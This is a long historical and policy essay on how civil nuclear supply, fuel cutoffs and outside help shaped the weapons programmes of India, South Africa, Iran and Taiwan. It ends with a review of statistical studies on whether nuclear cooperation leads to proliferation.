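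India refused full-scope safeguards, which put its fuel supply for Tarapur at risk. Under a 1963 agreement, General Electric had supplied two reactors there, and the United States had promised enriched fuel for thirty years. American officials had favoured this type of reactor partly because it would keep India dependent on American fuel, and that dependence now gave them the leverage they had intended. But Indian officials argued that Washington could not add new conditions to a contract it had signed fifteen years earlier.

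In June 1980 Carter overrode the law to send two more shipments of fuel, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and he wanted better relations with India. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel until 1993 and buy back the used fuel so that India could not reprocess it. India promised to use the French fuel only for peaceful purposes but never accepted full-scope safeguards. The United States had leverage because India could not make the fuel itself, but it gave up its main demand when it needed India for something else.

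India had begun preparing for another test in 1981, and in May 1982 Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior American diplomat, asked the Indian foreign secretary directly what was going on at the test site. Sarkar argues that the two sides reached an informal understanding that India would receive fuel for Tarapur in exchange for not testing. She acknowledges that this understanding is hard to trace in the documents, but Gandhi said publicly that month that no test was likely, and India did not test again until 1998. If there was a bargain, digging the test shafts had strengthened India's negotiating position.

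### What India did without Canada

India still had some outside help. In June 1976, a month after Canada ended its cooperation, the Soviet Union agreed to sell India 200 tons of heavy water, and deliveries arrived that December. The Soviet Union insisted on safeguards for the heavy water. The National Security Archive reports that Moscow had tried to talk India out of testing, but did not criticise the test and then took over from Canada.

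Indian engineers used what they had learned from the Canadians to complete the second Rajasthan reactor, which they connected to the grid in October 1980, and the first Madras reactor, which they connected in July 1983. Homi Sethna, who headed the atomic energy department in those years, said long afterwards that being refused know-how "was what helped us". But he had an obvious reason to remember it that way, and the reactors still took years to finish.

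The Canadian cutoff must have delayed the second Rajasthan reactor by less than about six years and five months, the time from the suspension to the grid connection, because the reactor was unfinished in 1974 and would have needed more work anyway. In 1979, Indian officials were still struggling to complete it. Canadian negotiators hoped that this would persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards, but it did not.

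The effect on performance is harder to separate from other causes. Sarkar writes that the power programme suffered after Canada left. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Indian officials also worried about the safety of the Tarapur reactors, because the reactors relied on American spare parts. Nuclear power provided only 3.2% of India's electricity when Sarkar published her book in 2022, a share that had barely changed in decades. But foreign companies had been allowed to sell to India again since 2008, so the cutoff cannot be the only reason the share stayed so low.

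The delays may also have limited India's supply of plutonium. On the day of the test, State Department analysts warned that two large reactors under construction, presumably those at Madras, would be free of safeguards and could eventually make enough plutonium for 50 to 70 weapons. The first began supplying power nine years later.

But India did not have to wait for those reactors. CIRUS kept running, and in 1985 engineers at Trombay started a second research reactor, Dhruva. Global Security Review describes Dhruva as modelled on CIRUS, and Sarkar calls it India's largest source of weapon-grade plutonium. Canada, unlike the Soviet Union in China, had left its partners well placed to copy their first reactor. It had helped Indians build and run CIRUS, and they had operated it for fourteen years when Canada withdrew in 1974.

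The test did not commit India to an arsenal. According to the National Security Archive, India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s, when Pakistan was building its own. Pakistan's program probably influenced that decision more than the cutoff did. But the cutoff strengthened India's resistance to outside control, and successive governments rejected full-scope safeguards even when accepting them would have restored American fuel supplies.

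### New rules for later buyers

The test exposed a gap in the suppliers' rules. An existing committee dealt with exports under the NPT, but France, a major supplier, had not signed the treaty. In early 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, whether or not they had signed the treaty. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer that one member had turned down could no longer count on getting better terms from another.

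France changed its practice too. In December 1974 it agreed to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant, but it abandoned the deal four years later under pressure from the United States and the French foreign ministry. It also asked India to renegotiate their contracts and promise not to use French-supplied material in an explosion, but India refused.

American law addressed the ambiguity of the word "peaceful". LegalFix's *Export policies relating to peaceful nuclear activities and international nuclear trade* reproduces the export policy in the U.S. Code, which requires a recipient without recognised nuclear weapons to promise not to use American supplies for "nuclear explosive devices", so a later buyer could not escape the promise by calling its device peaceful. The promise still depended on the buyer's good faith, but a breach would be much easier to identify.

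The new rules could not control what India already knew. Sethna told American diplomats that India had turned down requests from Brazil, Argentina and Egypt for sensitive technology, including reprocessing, and warned that he did not know how long this restraint would last. In 1977 a British diplomat told Indian officials that the suppliers planned to invite India to join them. The officials decided to refuse because they saw membership as a way of imposing the NPT on India indirectly.

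In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver that let it back into the nuclear trade without signing the NPT. The George W. Bush administration had pressed for the waiver to help American companies sell reactors, but those sales were slow to come. A 2010 Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents deterred foreign companies, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan the next year revived opposition to nuclear power in India. When Washington and New Delhi were negotiating in 2005, Arms Control Wonk had expected CIRUS to cause more trouble than any other Indian facility. India shut the reactor down in 2010, after half a century of operation, and continued to run Dhruva.

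## South Africa and Iran: reactor fuel refused, then made at home

India could keep CIRUS running after 1974 because it made the fuel itself. South Africa and Iran relied on the United States for fuel. Each had an American-supplied research reactor that needed enriched uranium, and the United States stopped supplying South Africa in 1976 and Iran after the 1979 revolution. South Africa loaded its first home-made fuel in 1982, and Iran announced its first test of a home-made fuel rod on 1 January 2012. By 2012 both countries had built enrichment plants, and South Africa had used its own to make six bombs.

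Critics of such cutoffs argue that refusing a country fuel pushes it to make its own. But the government may have wanted enrichment anyway and used the refusal to justify it. Dates can help distinguish these explanations, because a plant ordered before the refusal cannot have been a response to it.

### SAFARI-1 and the pilot plant

South Africa mined a lot of uranium, and in 1959 its government approved a domestic nuclear industry. Planning for a research reactor began the next year in cooperation with Atoms for Peace, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Africa*. The reactor, SAFARI-1, started up at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, in 1965. By the early 1970s the United States had sent 33 kg of highly enriched uranium for it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019).

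According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, the United States also provided 606 kg of uranium enriched to 2% and 5.4 tonnes of heavy water for a second reactor, SAFARI-2. South Africa had built it by 1967 as part of a plan to produce plutonium, but abandoned the project in 1969 because it was taking resources from an enrichment programme that had begun in 1967. The government therefore chose enrichment while the United States was still supplying both of its reactors.

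Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled its bombs, gives the most detailed insider's account. The enrichment process, which he calls indigenous, mixed uranium hexafluoride with hydrogen and whirled the gas through fixed tubes, which moved the heavier molecules outward. Prime Minister John Vorster announced the work to Parliament in July 1970. He stressed its peaceful purpose and offered to accept safeguards under certain conditions.

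| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Enrichment programme begins |
| 1969 | Laboratory results are good enough for a pilot plant |
| 1971 | Construction of the pilot plant starts |
| End of 1974 | First stages of the plant run |
| 1976 | United States refuses fuel for SAFARI-1 |
| March 1977 | Whole plant runs |
| January 1978 | Operators draw off the first highly enriched uranium |
| 1982 | SAFARI-1 receives its first home-made fuel |

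The American refusal to supply fuel came five years after construction began and more than a year after the first stages started running, so it cannot be why South Africa built the plant. The plant may even have prompted the refusal. The Nuclear Museum links the American decision to South Africa's refusal to sign the NPT, but other accounts date the fuel suspension to 1975 and describe it as a protest against the plant.

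### What the refusal changed

The refusal of fuel affected SAFARI-1 most. To save fuel, its operators cut the power from 20 megawatts to 5 and shortened its hours. In 1978 South Africa began a project to make fuel elements, according to Polity's *Looking back and forward as SA's Safari-1 reactor marks its fiftieth anniversary* (2015), and the first were ready four years later. They contained 45%-enriched uranium from the pilot plant. The reactor's use then fell to its lowest level ever, because the government cared more about bombs and fuel for power stations.

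The refusal may have slowed the bomb programme slightly. Stumpf writes that South Africa built fewer than one bomb a year, in step with the output of the enrichment plant, so the supply of uranium limited how fast it could build them. Any uranium-235 used in SAFARI-1's fuel was unavailable for a weapon.

South Africa's second, larger enrichment plant, which supplied the Koeberg power station near Cape Town, is a better example for the critics. The US Department of Energy had a contract with the South African utility to enrich Koeberg's uranium. After the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, the United States refused to let the enriched uranium go to France, where a company was to make it into fuel, but still demanded payment for the enrichment. South Africa built the second plant in these years. It reached full production in 1988 and closed in 1995 because its product cost too much in an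 oversupplied market. A country that could rely on foreign enrichment would have had little commercial reason to run such a plant.

Even so, Vorster had approved industrial development of the process in 1970, and the pilot plant was a test bed for the larger one. The refusal probably made the larger plant easier to justify. Local enrichment did not solve Koeberg's immediate problem, since the station began delivering power in 1984, two years before the pilot plant made the first local uranium for it.

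### Six bombs, built and dismantled

The weapons work also predates the fuel refusal. In 1971 the minister of mines approved preliminary research on nuclear explosives, officially for mining and construction. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that a team tested a scale model of a gun-type device with a non-nuclear projectile in May 1974. That year Vorster approved the development of an explosive and an underground test site. Stumpf insists that the purpose remained peaceful until about 1977. He had reason to present the programme favourably, but if he is wrong, the military aim began earlier and the fuel refusal explains even less of it.

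South Africa prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert and abandoned it in August 1977, after the superpowers found it and protested. In April 1978 the government adopted a strategy for using the bomb to get outside help. The first stage, and the only one it ever carried out, was to keep the weapons secret. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, the government would privately tell the United States and perhaps other powers about the weapons. If that failed, it would announce them publicly or set one off underground.

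In November 1979 the pilot plant supplied the first uranium for a device, enriched to only about 80%. Production had stopped in August, when the hexafluoride reacted with the hydrogen inside the plant, and the operators could not withdraw highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. The state arms company, Armscor, completed its first bomb in December 1982. In 1985 the government limited the arsenal to seven bombs, and it had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989.

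Within months, De Klerk ordered the programme closed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and Stumpf writes that the bombs were no longer needed and might be a liability. Technicians began dismantling the bombs in July 1990 and had nearly finished when South Africa joined the NPT a year later. De Klerk disclosed the programme to the public in March 1993.

The government also destroyed about 12,000 documents on the programme, according to South African History Online. Some have explained this as an effort to stop a later government from rebuilding the weapons. But the government could not erase what the engineers knew, and it kept the uranium. In 2011 South Africa returned 6.3 kg of the American-supplied material to the United States, but it still has several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, including what it made for the bombs, and regards this stock as a strategic national asset.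 Its government had decided it no longer wanted the weapons, but the country kept much of what it would need to make them again.

Stumpf does blame American pressure for South Africa's failure to seriously consider joining the NPT. He writes that the pressure convinced the government that joining would bring no benefit without political reform at home. This is plausible, though South Africa had already stayed out of the treaty for years before Washington withheld any fuel.

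### The Tehran reactor and the students at MIT

In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a 5-megawatt research reactor for the University of Tehran. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, the reactor came with 5.58 kg of highly enriched uranium and with hot cells, the shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. NTI estimates that the reactor could make up to 600 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, 8 kg would take more than thirteen years.

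In 1974 the Shah set a goal of generating about 23,000 megawatts of electricity from nuclear power, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran had far too few engineers for that, so its atomic energy organisation paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to teach several dozen Iranians in a special master's programme in nuclear engineering, which began in 1975 despite the objections of many MIT students. The course prepared the Iranians to work on power reactors, but it could not have taught them to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines Iran later used to enrich uranium, because American centrifuge work was classified.

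After the revolution, some of the graduates stayed abroad and others went home, and a few later held senior posts in Iran's nuclear programme. The best-known Iranian nuclear official with an MIT degree is Ali Akbar Salehi, who took his doctorate there in 1977. He headed Iran's atomic energy organisation when it began enriching uranium to 20% in February 2010. In 2015 he and the American energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, an MIT physicist, negotiated the technical terms of a nuclear agreement. Salehi's education helped Iran expand its programme and later negotiate limits on it.

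### Argentine fuel and Pakistani centrifuges

After the revolution, the United States stopped supplying highly enriched uranium for the Tehran reactor. PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010) also records that work on the Bushehr power station ended in July 1979, when the West German builder left because Iran had not paid. Under the Shah, Iran had bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but it received no enriched uranium from that investment after he fell.

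In May 1987, after 18 months of talks, Argentina agreed to replace the United States as supplier and provide a new core for $5.5 million. Argentine engineers converted the reactor to uranium enriched just below 20%, and the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement*, which put the transfer under the agency's supervision, took effect in December 1988. Unlike at Dalat, the change of supplier moved the reactor's fuel further from weapon material.

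The same year it signed with Argentina, Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. Iran bought more drawings and parts in the mid-1990s. Iran's first working centrifuge, the IR-1, is a copy of one of Khan's machines, and Iranian engineers later developed faster ones.

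| What Iran acquired | Main outside source |
|---|---|
| Tehran reactor, hot cells and first fuel | United States |
| Advanced training of reactor engineers | United States, among others |
| Conversion of the reactor and fuel from the 1990s | Argentina |
| Isfahan research centre and a small training reactor | China |
| Centrifuge designs and first components | Khan network |
| Completed Bushehr power station and its fuel | Russia |

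American help gave Iran a reactor and people who understood reactors, but the enrichment technology came from Khan. The reactor did contribute to one militarily relevant activity. According to NTI, Iranian scientists irradiated fuel pellets in it between 1988 and 1992 and used them in reprocessing experiments that they did not declare to the IAEA. The experiments taught them some plutonium chemistry, but Iran chose enrichment instead. Even if the United States had recovered everything it had supplied, Iran would still have had its centrifuges.

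### The failed swap and the step to 20%

Iran began loading the Argentine fuel in about 1993. Albright (2009), in *Annual Future Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Requirements for the Tehran Research Reactor*, puts the quantity at 116 kg and says no other country had since been willing to sell Iran more. A reactor of this kind uses up about 1.25 grams of uranium-235 per megawatt-day of heat, or about 2.3 kg a year at a constant 5 megawatts. The Argentine fuel held about 23 kg of uranium-235, only part of which a reactor can burn. Iran made the fuel last almost two decades by running the reactor at 3 megawatts, and evidently not all the time.

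By 2009 the Tehran reactor's fuel was running out, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it buy more. Iran had been enriching uranium to about 3.5% at its Natanz plant, which an exile group had exposed in 2002, and Western governments wanted the enriched uranium out of the country. On 1 October 2009, Iran reportedly agreed to send much of it abroad (Jones 2009, *Fueling the Tehran Research Reactor*). Russia would enrich it to 19.75%, France would make it into fuel elements, and Iran would receive them for the reactor.

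Iran accepted the deal and then rejected it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tehran Research Reactor*. It would have had to give up about 1,200 kg of uranium and then wait roughly a year for the fuel. Iranian critics thought the fuel might never come, and the government asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. The Western governments refused because, for them, the purpose of the deal was to remove the uranium first.

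Iran started enriching to about 20% in February 2010. In May it made a new agreement with Brazil and Turkey to store 1,200 kg in Turkey. The United States and its partners turned this down too. Iran's stock had grown since October, so sending out the same 1,200 kg would leave more in Iran, and Iran intended to keep enriching to 20%. *Iran tests first domestically made nuclear fuel rod* (2012) reports the announcement that scientists had put the rod into the reactor's core, less than two years after enrichment to 20% began.

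Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work, which shows how much the jump from 3.5% to 20% mattered. It equals P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where P, W and F are the amounts of product, waste and feed; p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each; and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The table applies the formula to natural uranium, assuming waste with 0.3% uranium-235 and the same amount of uranium-235 in each product.

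| Enrichment | Share of the work needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 97% |

In making fuel for a research reactor, Iran did about three-quarters of the work that had separated its 3.5% uranium from weapons grade.

### Cause or pretext

Iran's enrichment programme, unlike South Africa's, began after the cutoff. Iran told the IAEA that it started centrifuge research in 1985, six years after the Americans stopped supplying fuel. It had also lost its French enrichment supplies, and it found no other source when its Argentine fuel was running low. After that experience, a government could reasonably want a fuel supply that no other country could cut off.

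But the fuel dispute is a poor explanation for what Iran did next. Iran bought Khan's centrifuge designs in 1987, the same year a deal with Argentina solved the Tehran reactor's fuel problem, and Bushehr later ran on Russian fuel. Iran also had a military reason to be interested in enrichment, because at the time of the purchase it was at war with Iraq, which had bombed Bushehr and was using chemical weapons. It then hid its centrifuge work for years. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports that Iran has always called its programme peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

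Iran also enriched far more uranium than the reactor needed. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, containing as much as 265 kg of uranium-235. The Tehran reactor, which runs on 20% fuel, would take more than a century at full power to use up that much uranium-235.

Some of Iran's decisions do look like responses to suppliers. In January 2014 it stopped enriching above 5% under an interim agreement, and the 2015 deal let it import fuel for the Tehran reactor. It resumed 20% enrichment in January 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. So Iran was willing, at least for a time, to give up 20% enrichment in return for fuel and an end to sanctions, but it never agreed to stop enriching altogether.

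The cutoff probably made Iran distrust promises of foreign fuel, and the 2009 shortage gave it a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20%. But the centrifuge plants are better explained by a wish to have enrichment, and perhaps the option of a bomb, regardless of what suppliers did. In both South Africa and Iran, the enrichment plant was already running before it was needed to make fuel for the research reactor. Withholding a few kilograms of reactor fuel from a country that can already enrich uranium gives the supplier little leverage and gives the plant a respectable use.

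### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in. Before the attacks Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three declared enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assessed the damage from satellite images:

- At Natanz, the bombs destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant and extensively damaged the underground halls.
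- The plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, probably suffered very significant damage.
- At Isfahan, the attacks damaged the plants that converted uranium and made fuel, including an area for producing uranium metal.
- The unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab took a hit.

The American-supplied Tehran reactor survived, and the IAEA found no sign that anyone had attacked it. Several of the plants Iran had built to become independent of foreign fuel were destroyed.

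President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but early intelligence assessments cited in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) put the delay at perhaps only months. Iranian officials later said the damage had stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Nobody outside Iran can confirm this. Inspectors left at the end of June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation. A September agreement to bring the inspectors back collapsed within three months.

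The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. By November the large-scale fighting had mostly ended, but there was no settlement. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since the first war.

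Bombing also made the uranium harder to account for. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The Arms Control Association says it probably survived the 2025 strikes. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at an entrance.

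Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has in storage, because in 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks.

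### Whether knowledge can be bombed

Israel also attacked Iran's nuclear scientists. Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how* gives an early count, which includes nine killed in the opening wave. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* later put the total at almost 20, and many of their relatives died with them. The Israeli military said the nine had decades of experience developing nuclear weapons.

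Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, argued that these deaths would make it almost impossible for Iran to build weapons from whatever uranium and equipment had survived. In an interview carried by Dawn, he said losing the whole group had set the programme back "by quite a number of years". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, replied that the blueprints would still exist and that a new generation of PhD students would work out the rest. He accepted that killing scientists and bombing plants together would cause a longer delay than either alone.

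In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) argues that killing experts does not erase what they have already taught others. Her main example is Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. After his assassination in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered 20% enrichment, more advanced centrifuges and less monitoring unless Iran got relief from sanctions. Iran could still enrich uranium without him, but enrichment was never his speciality, so the example is better evidence of how the killing affected Iranian politics than of whether anyone could replace him as a weapon designer.

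The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Thousands of Iranians have worked on centrifuges, and no plausible number of killings would remove what they know. Weapon design depends on a much smaller group, whose members may have learned things by experiment that they never wrote down. Losing most of that group at once could set the work back by years, as Zarka claimed. But Iran has had a long time to keep records and train successors, and outsiders do not know how well it did so. For comparison, China's designers needed only a few years to design a bomb without the blueprints the Soviets had promised.

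Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Russian broadcaster Vesti on 5 December 2026 that bombing could not destroy Iran's knowledge and that the dead professors' students were now working as engineers. He has as much reason to understate the losses as Zarka had to overstate them. Iran's idle enrichment plants don't prove that the knowledge is lost, because engineers who know exactly how to rebuild a plant may hold off if they expect another bombing.

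The attacks could also have made Iran want a bomb more. Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reported that Sima Shine, a former research chief of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in July that the dominant voices in Iran now considered nuclear weapons a necessity. She added that Iran might still decide against building a bomb. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, thought the attacks had not fundamentally changed Iran's motives. These are informed guesses by retired officials of a country at war with Iran, and no Iranian decision on weapons is publicly known.

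Unlike knowledge, uranium can be removed from a country. In December 2015, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal. In November 2026, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later, El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported that the foreign minister was open to a deal on the enriched uranium, as long as it stayed in Iran.

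## Taiwan and the statistics: how often civil nuclear help led to weapons

Taiwan had the same model of Canadian reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. It also had trained engineers, a nuclear-armed enemy across the strait and, twice, a project to separate plutonium. It never built a bomb, largely because the United States could withhold things Taiwan could not replace.

Similar help therefore ended very differently in India and Taiwan. To find out which outcome is more typical, several political scientists have compared countries that received nuclear help with countries that did not. Their results conflict, partly because they counted different kinds of help.

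### A reactor like India's

In 1965 Taiwan set up its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research inside the same security perimeter as the Chungshan Institute, which housed its weapons work. Construction of the Taiwan Research Reactor began there in September 1969, and it started running in April 1973, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taiwan*. The reactor had the same output as CIRUS, so it too could have made about 12 kg of plutonium a year.

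Taiwan needed a reprocessing plant to use that plutonium in a weapon. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) records that France helped Taiwan with reprocessing from 1975. The CIA had already concluded by 1974 that Taiwan was running its small nuclear programme with a weapon option in mind.

For this option, according to a document published by the National Security Archive, Taiwan wanted the materials, engineering know-how and plants to make a bomb within a few months, but had no specific intention of making one. A few months was presumably too short for Beijing or Washington to intervene.

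### What the United States could threaten

Under pressure from the State Department, senior Taiwanese officials promised to keep the programme peaceful, but few American officials were sure they would. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* mentions an official at the U.S. embassy in Taipei who refused to guarantee that Taiwan would avoid suspect work. In 1976 Washington found more signs of interest in reprocessing, and Ambassador Leonard Unger raised the matter with Taiwan's top leaders. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave new assurances, which also proved unreliable. Within months the Carter administration was trying to redirect all of Taiwan's nuclear research away from military uses.

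The United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities, accept extra verification and return the separated plutonium America had supplied. It also sought permission to remove the research reactor's used fuel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. The United States could not take back what Taiwanese scientists knew, but it kept track of what they were doing by working with them on permitted projects.

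The research reactor did not need enriched uranium, so the United States could not have stopped it by withholding that fuel. But Taiwan was also building nuclear power stations, which ran on enriched uranium from the United States. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly as oil, and was counting on nuclear power to change that. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes a 1977 meeting where Taiwanese officials discussed how to answer the American demands. Most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

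Miller, who takes this account from a master's thesis, also gives a key role to Washington's threats to abandon Taiwan's defence and cut off foreign aid. Since Taiwan faced all these threats at once, we can't tell from its decision how much the fuel threat would have achieved alone. India was in a stronger position when the United States withheld fuel for Tarapur. It did not rely on Washington for its defence, and it eventually got its fuel from France.

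### The second attempt

In the late 1980s Taiwan began building another secret plant to separate plutonium. The United States found out from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a leading engineer in the weapons programme. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* reports that Chang had been working for the CIA. In January 1988 the agency got him out of Taiwan. American officials believed his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could work out who had supplied it.

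Under American pressure, Taiwan had stopped work on the plant and shut the research reactor by late March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Taiwan denied that it had planned to make nuclear weapons. The United States and the IAEA then worked to have the weapons facilities at the Chungshan Institute dismantled. Chang, by then 73, said in a video conference reported by the Taipei Times (2017) that he had been worried about ambitious politicians of any party, including military strongmen.

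Pressure in the 1970s stopped Taiwan's first attempt but left it able to try again. About ten years later it still had a suitable reactor and people who knew how to use it. It also seems that the extra verification did not detect the new plant, since the United States learned of it from an informant. In 1988 the United States went further and had the research reactor shut, which took away the engineers' best source of plutonium. They still had their know-how, and Taiwan still had its power stations, and Miller notes that even ordinary power reactors make plutonium that would work in a weapon. But to separate it, the engineers would have needed a reprocessing plant and a government willing to risk another confrontation with the United States.

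Other friends of the United States faced similar pressure. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, after Washington threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless Seoul dropped its planned reprocessing plant. Sweden had designed its early nuclear programme to produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons, but its reactors used American heavy water, and the cheaper reactors it later preferred needed American enriched fuel. Miller concedes that these are easy cases for his argument, because countries that depend on American protection have more reason than most to give way.

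### Help with the hardest steps

Kroenig compiled data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He looked only at what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help with designing or building a bomb, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. This excludes research reactors, power stations and scientific exchanges.

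He identified twelve recipients: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea. Of these, only China, Israel and Pakistan had acquired the bomb by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Six other countries had acquired it by 2000 without sensitive assistance.

Kroenig then estimated how much the assistance changed the yearly risk that a country that had not yet acquired the bomb would do so. In his model, the risk is h(t) = h₀(t)·exp(βx), where h₀(t) is the baseline risk and x is 1 if the country has received assistance and 0 otherwise, so assistance multiplies the risk by exp(β). In the main version, which also controls for wealth, industry, alliances, enduring rivalries, trade and type of government, β is 2.093, which corresponds to a risk about eight times as high.

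| Countries compared | Risk with sensitive help, relative to without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| Only countries with a weapons programme | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
| Recipients and similar non-recipients | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

The ranges, which follow from his coefficients and standard errors, are wide because the estimates rest on only three successes. Kroenig reports that his finding holds if he drops any one of China, Israel or Pakistan, but loses statistical significance if he drops any two. China is also a disputed success, because historians disagree about how much Soviet aid contributed to its bomb.

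The list of recipients is debatable too. It leaves out India, perhaps because the American company Vitro, whose designs India used for its reprocessing plant, was not a government. Adding India would probably strengthen the result. The list also leaves out Yugoslavia, which would weaken the result because it learned reprocessing from Norwegian engineers and never built a bomb.

Still, this kind of help probably makes a difference, because a supplier who provides a working enrichment or reprocessing plant saves the recipient years of trial and error. But a country's own industry mattered even more in the same model. Countries that produced steel and had more than 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity had about thirty times the risk of otherwise similar countries below that threshold.

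### Reactors, training and civil agreements

Most of the help under Atoms for Peace was the ordinary civil kind that Kroenig excluded. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) concluded that this help was dangerous too, because even training scientists or supplying a research reactor makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. His data, described in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, covered more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000.

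Civil help could have this effect by making a bomb cheaper, since a government that already employs nuclear engineers has less to pay for if it later feels threatened and decides it wants one. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow published a related study of the IAEA's technical aid in 2014. In Miller's summary, they found that countries were more likely to engage in weapons activity if they had received the agency's help with the fuel cycle (the production and handling of reactor fuel). The finding is awkward for the IAEA because it both provides this aid and inspects the countries that receive it.

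Four researchers replied to Fuhrmann the following year in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig, one of the four, had found the opposite of Fuhrmann's result in his own data. Countries that received foreign help with a research or power reactor were less likely to acquire the bomb, and in some versions of his test the difference was statistically significant. He suggested that countries might be giving up weapons in return for civil help, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended.

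An agreement is also a rough measure of help, because it may lead to a large programme or to nothing. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. If these countries were still more likely to seek a bomb, know-how from a power programme cannot be the reason. They may have received other help, or signed because they were already interested in weapons.

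### Power stations

Miller avoided this problem by counting power reactors that countries had begun to build. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear power programme and never pursued a bomb. He also compared the yearly rates at which countries with and without power reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Multiplying his percentages by the number of yearly observations shows how few cases they are based on.

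| Status in a given year | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Starts / yearly observations |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 14 / 5,606 |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 1 / 592 |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 11 / 5,418 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 4 / 780 |

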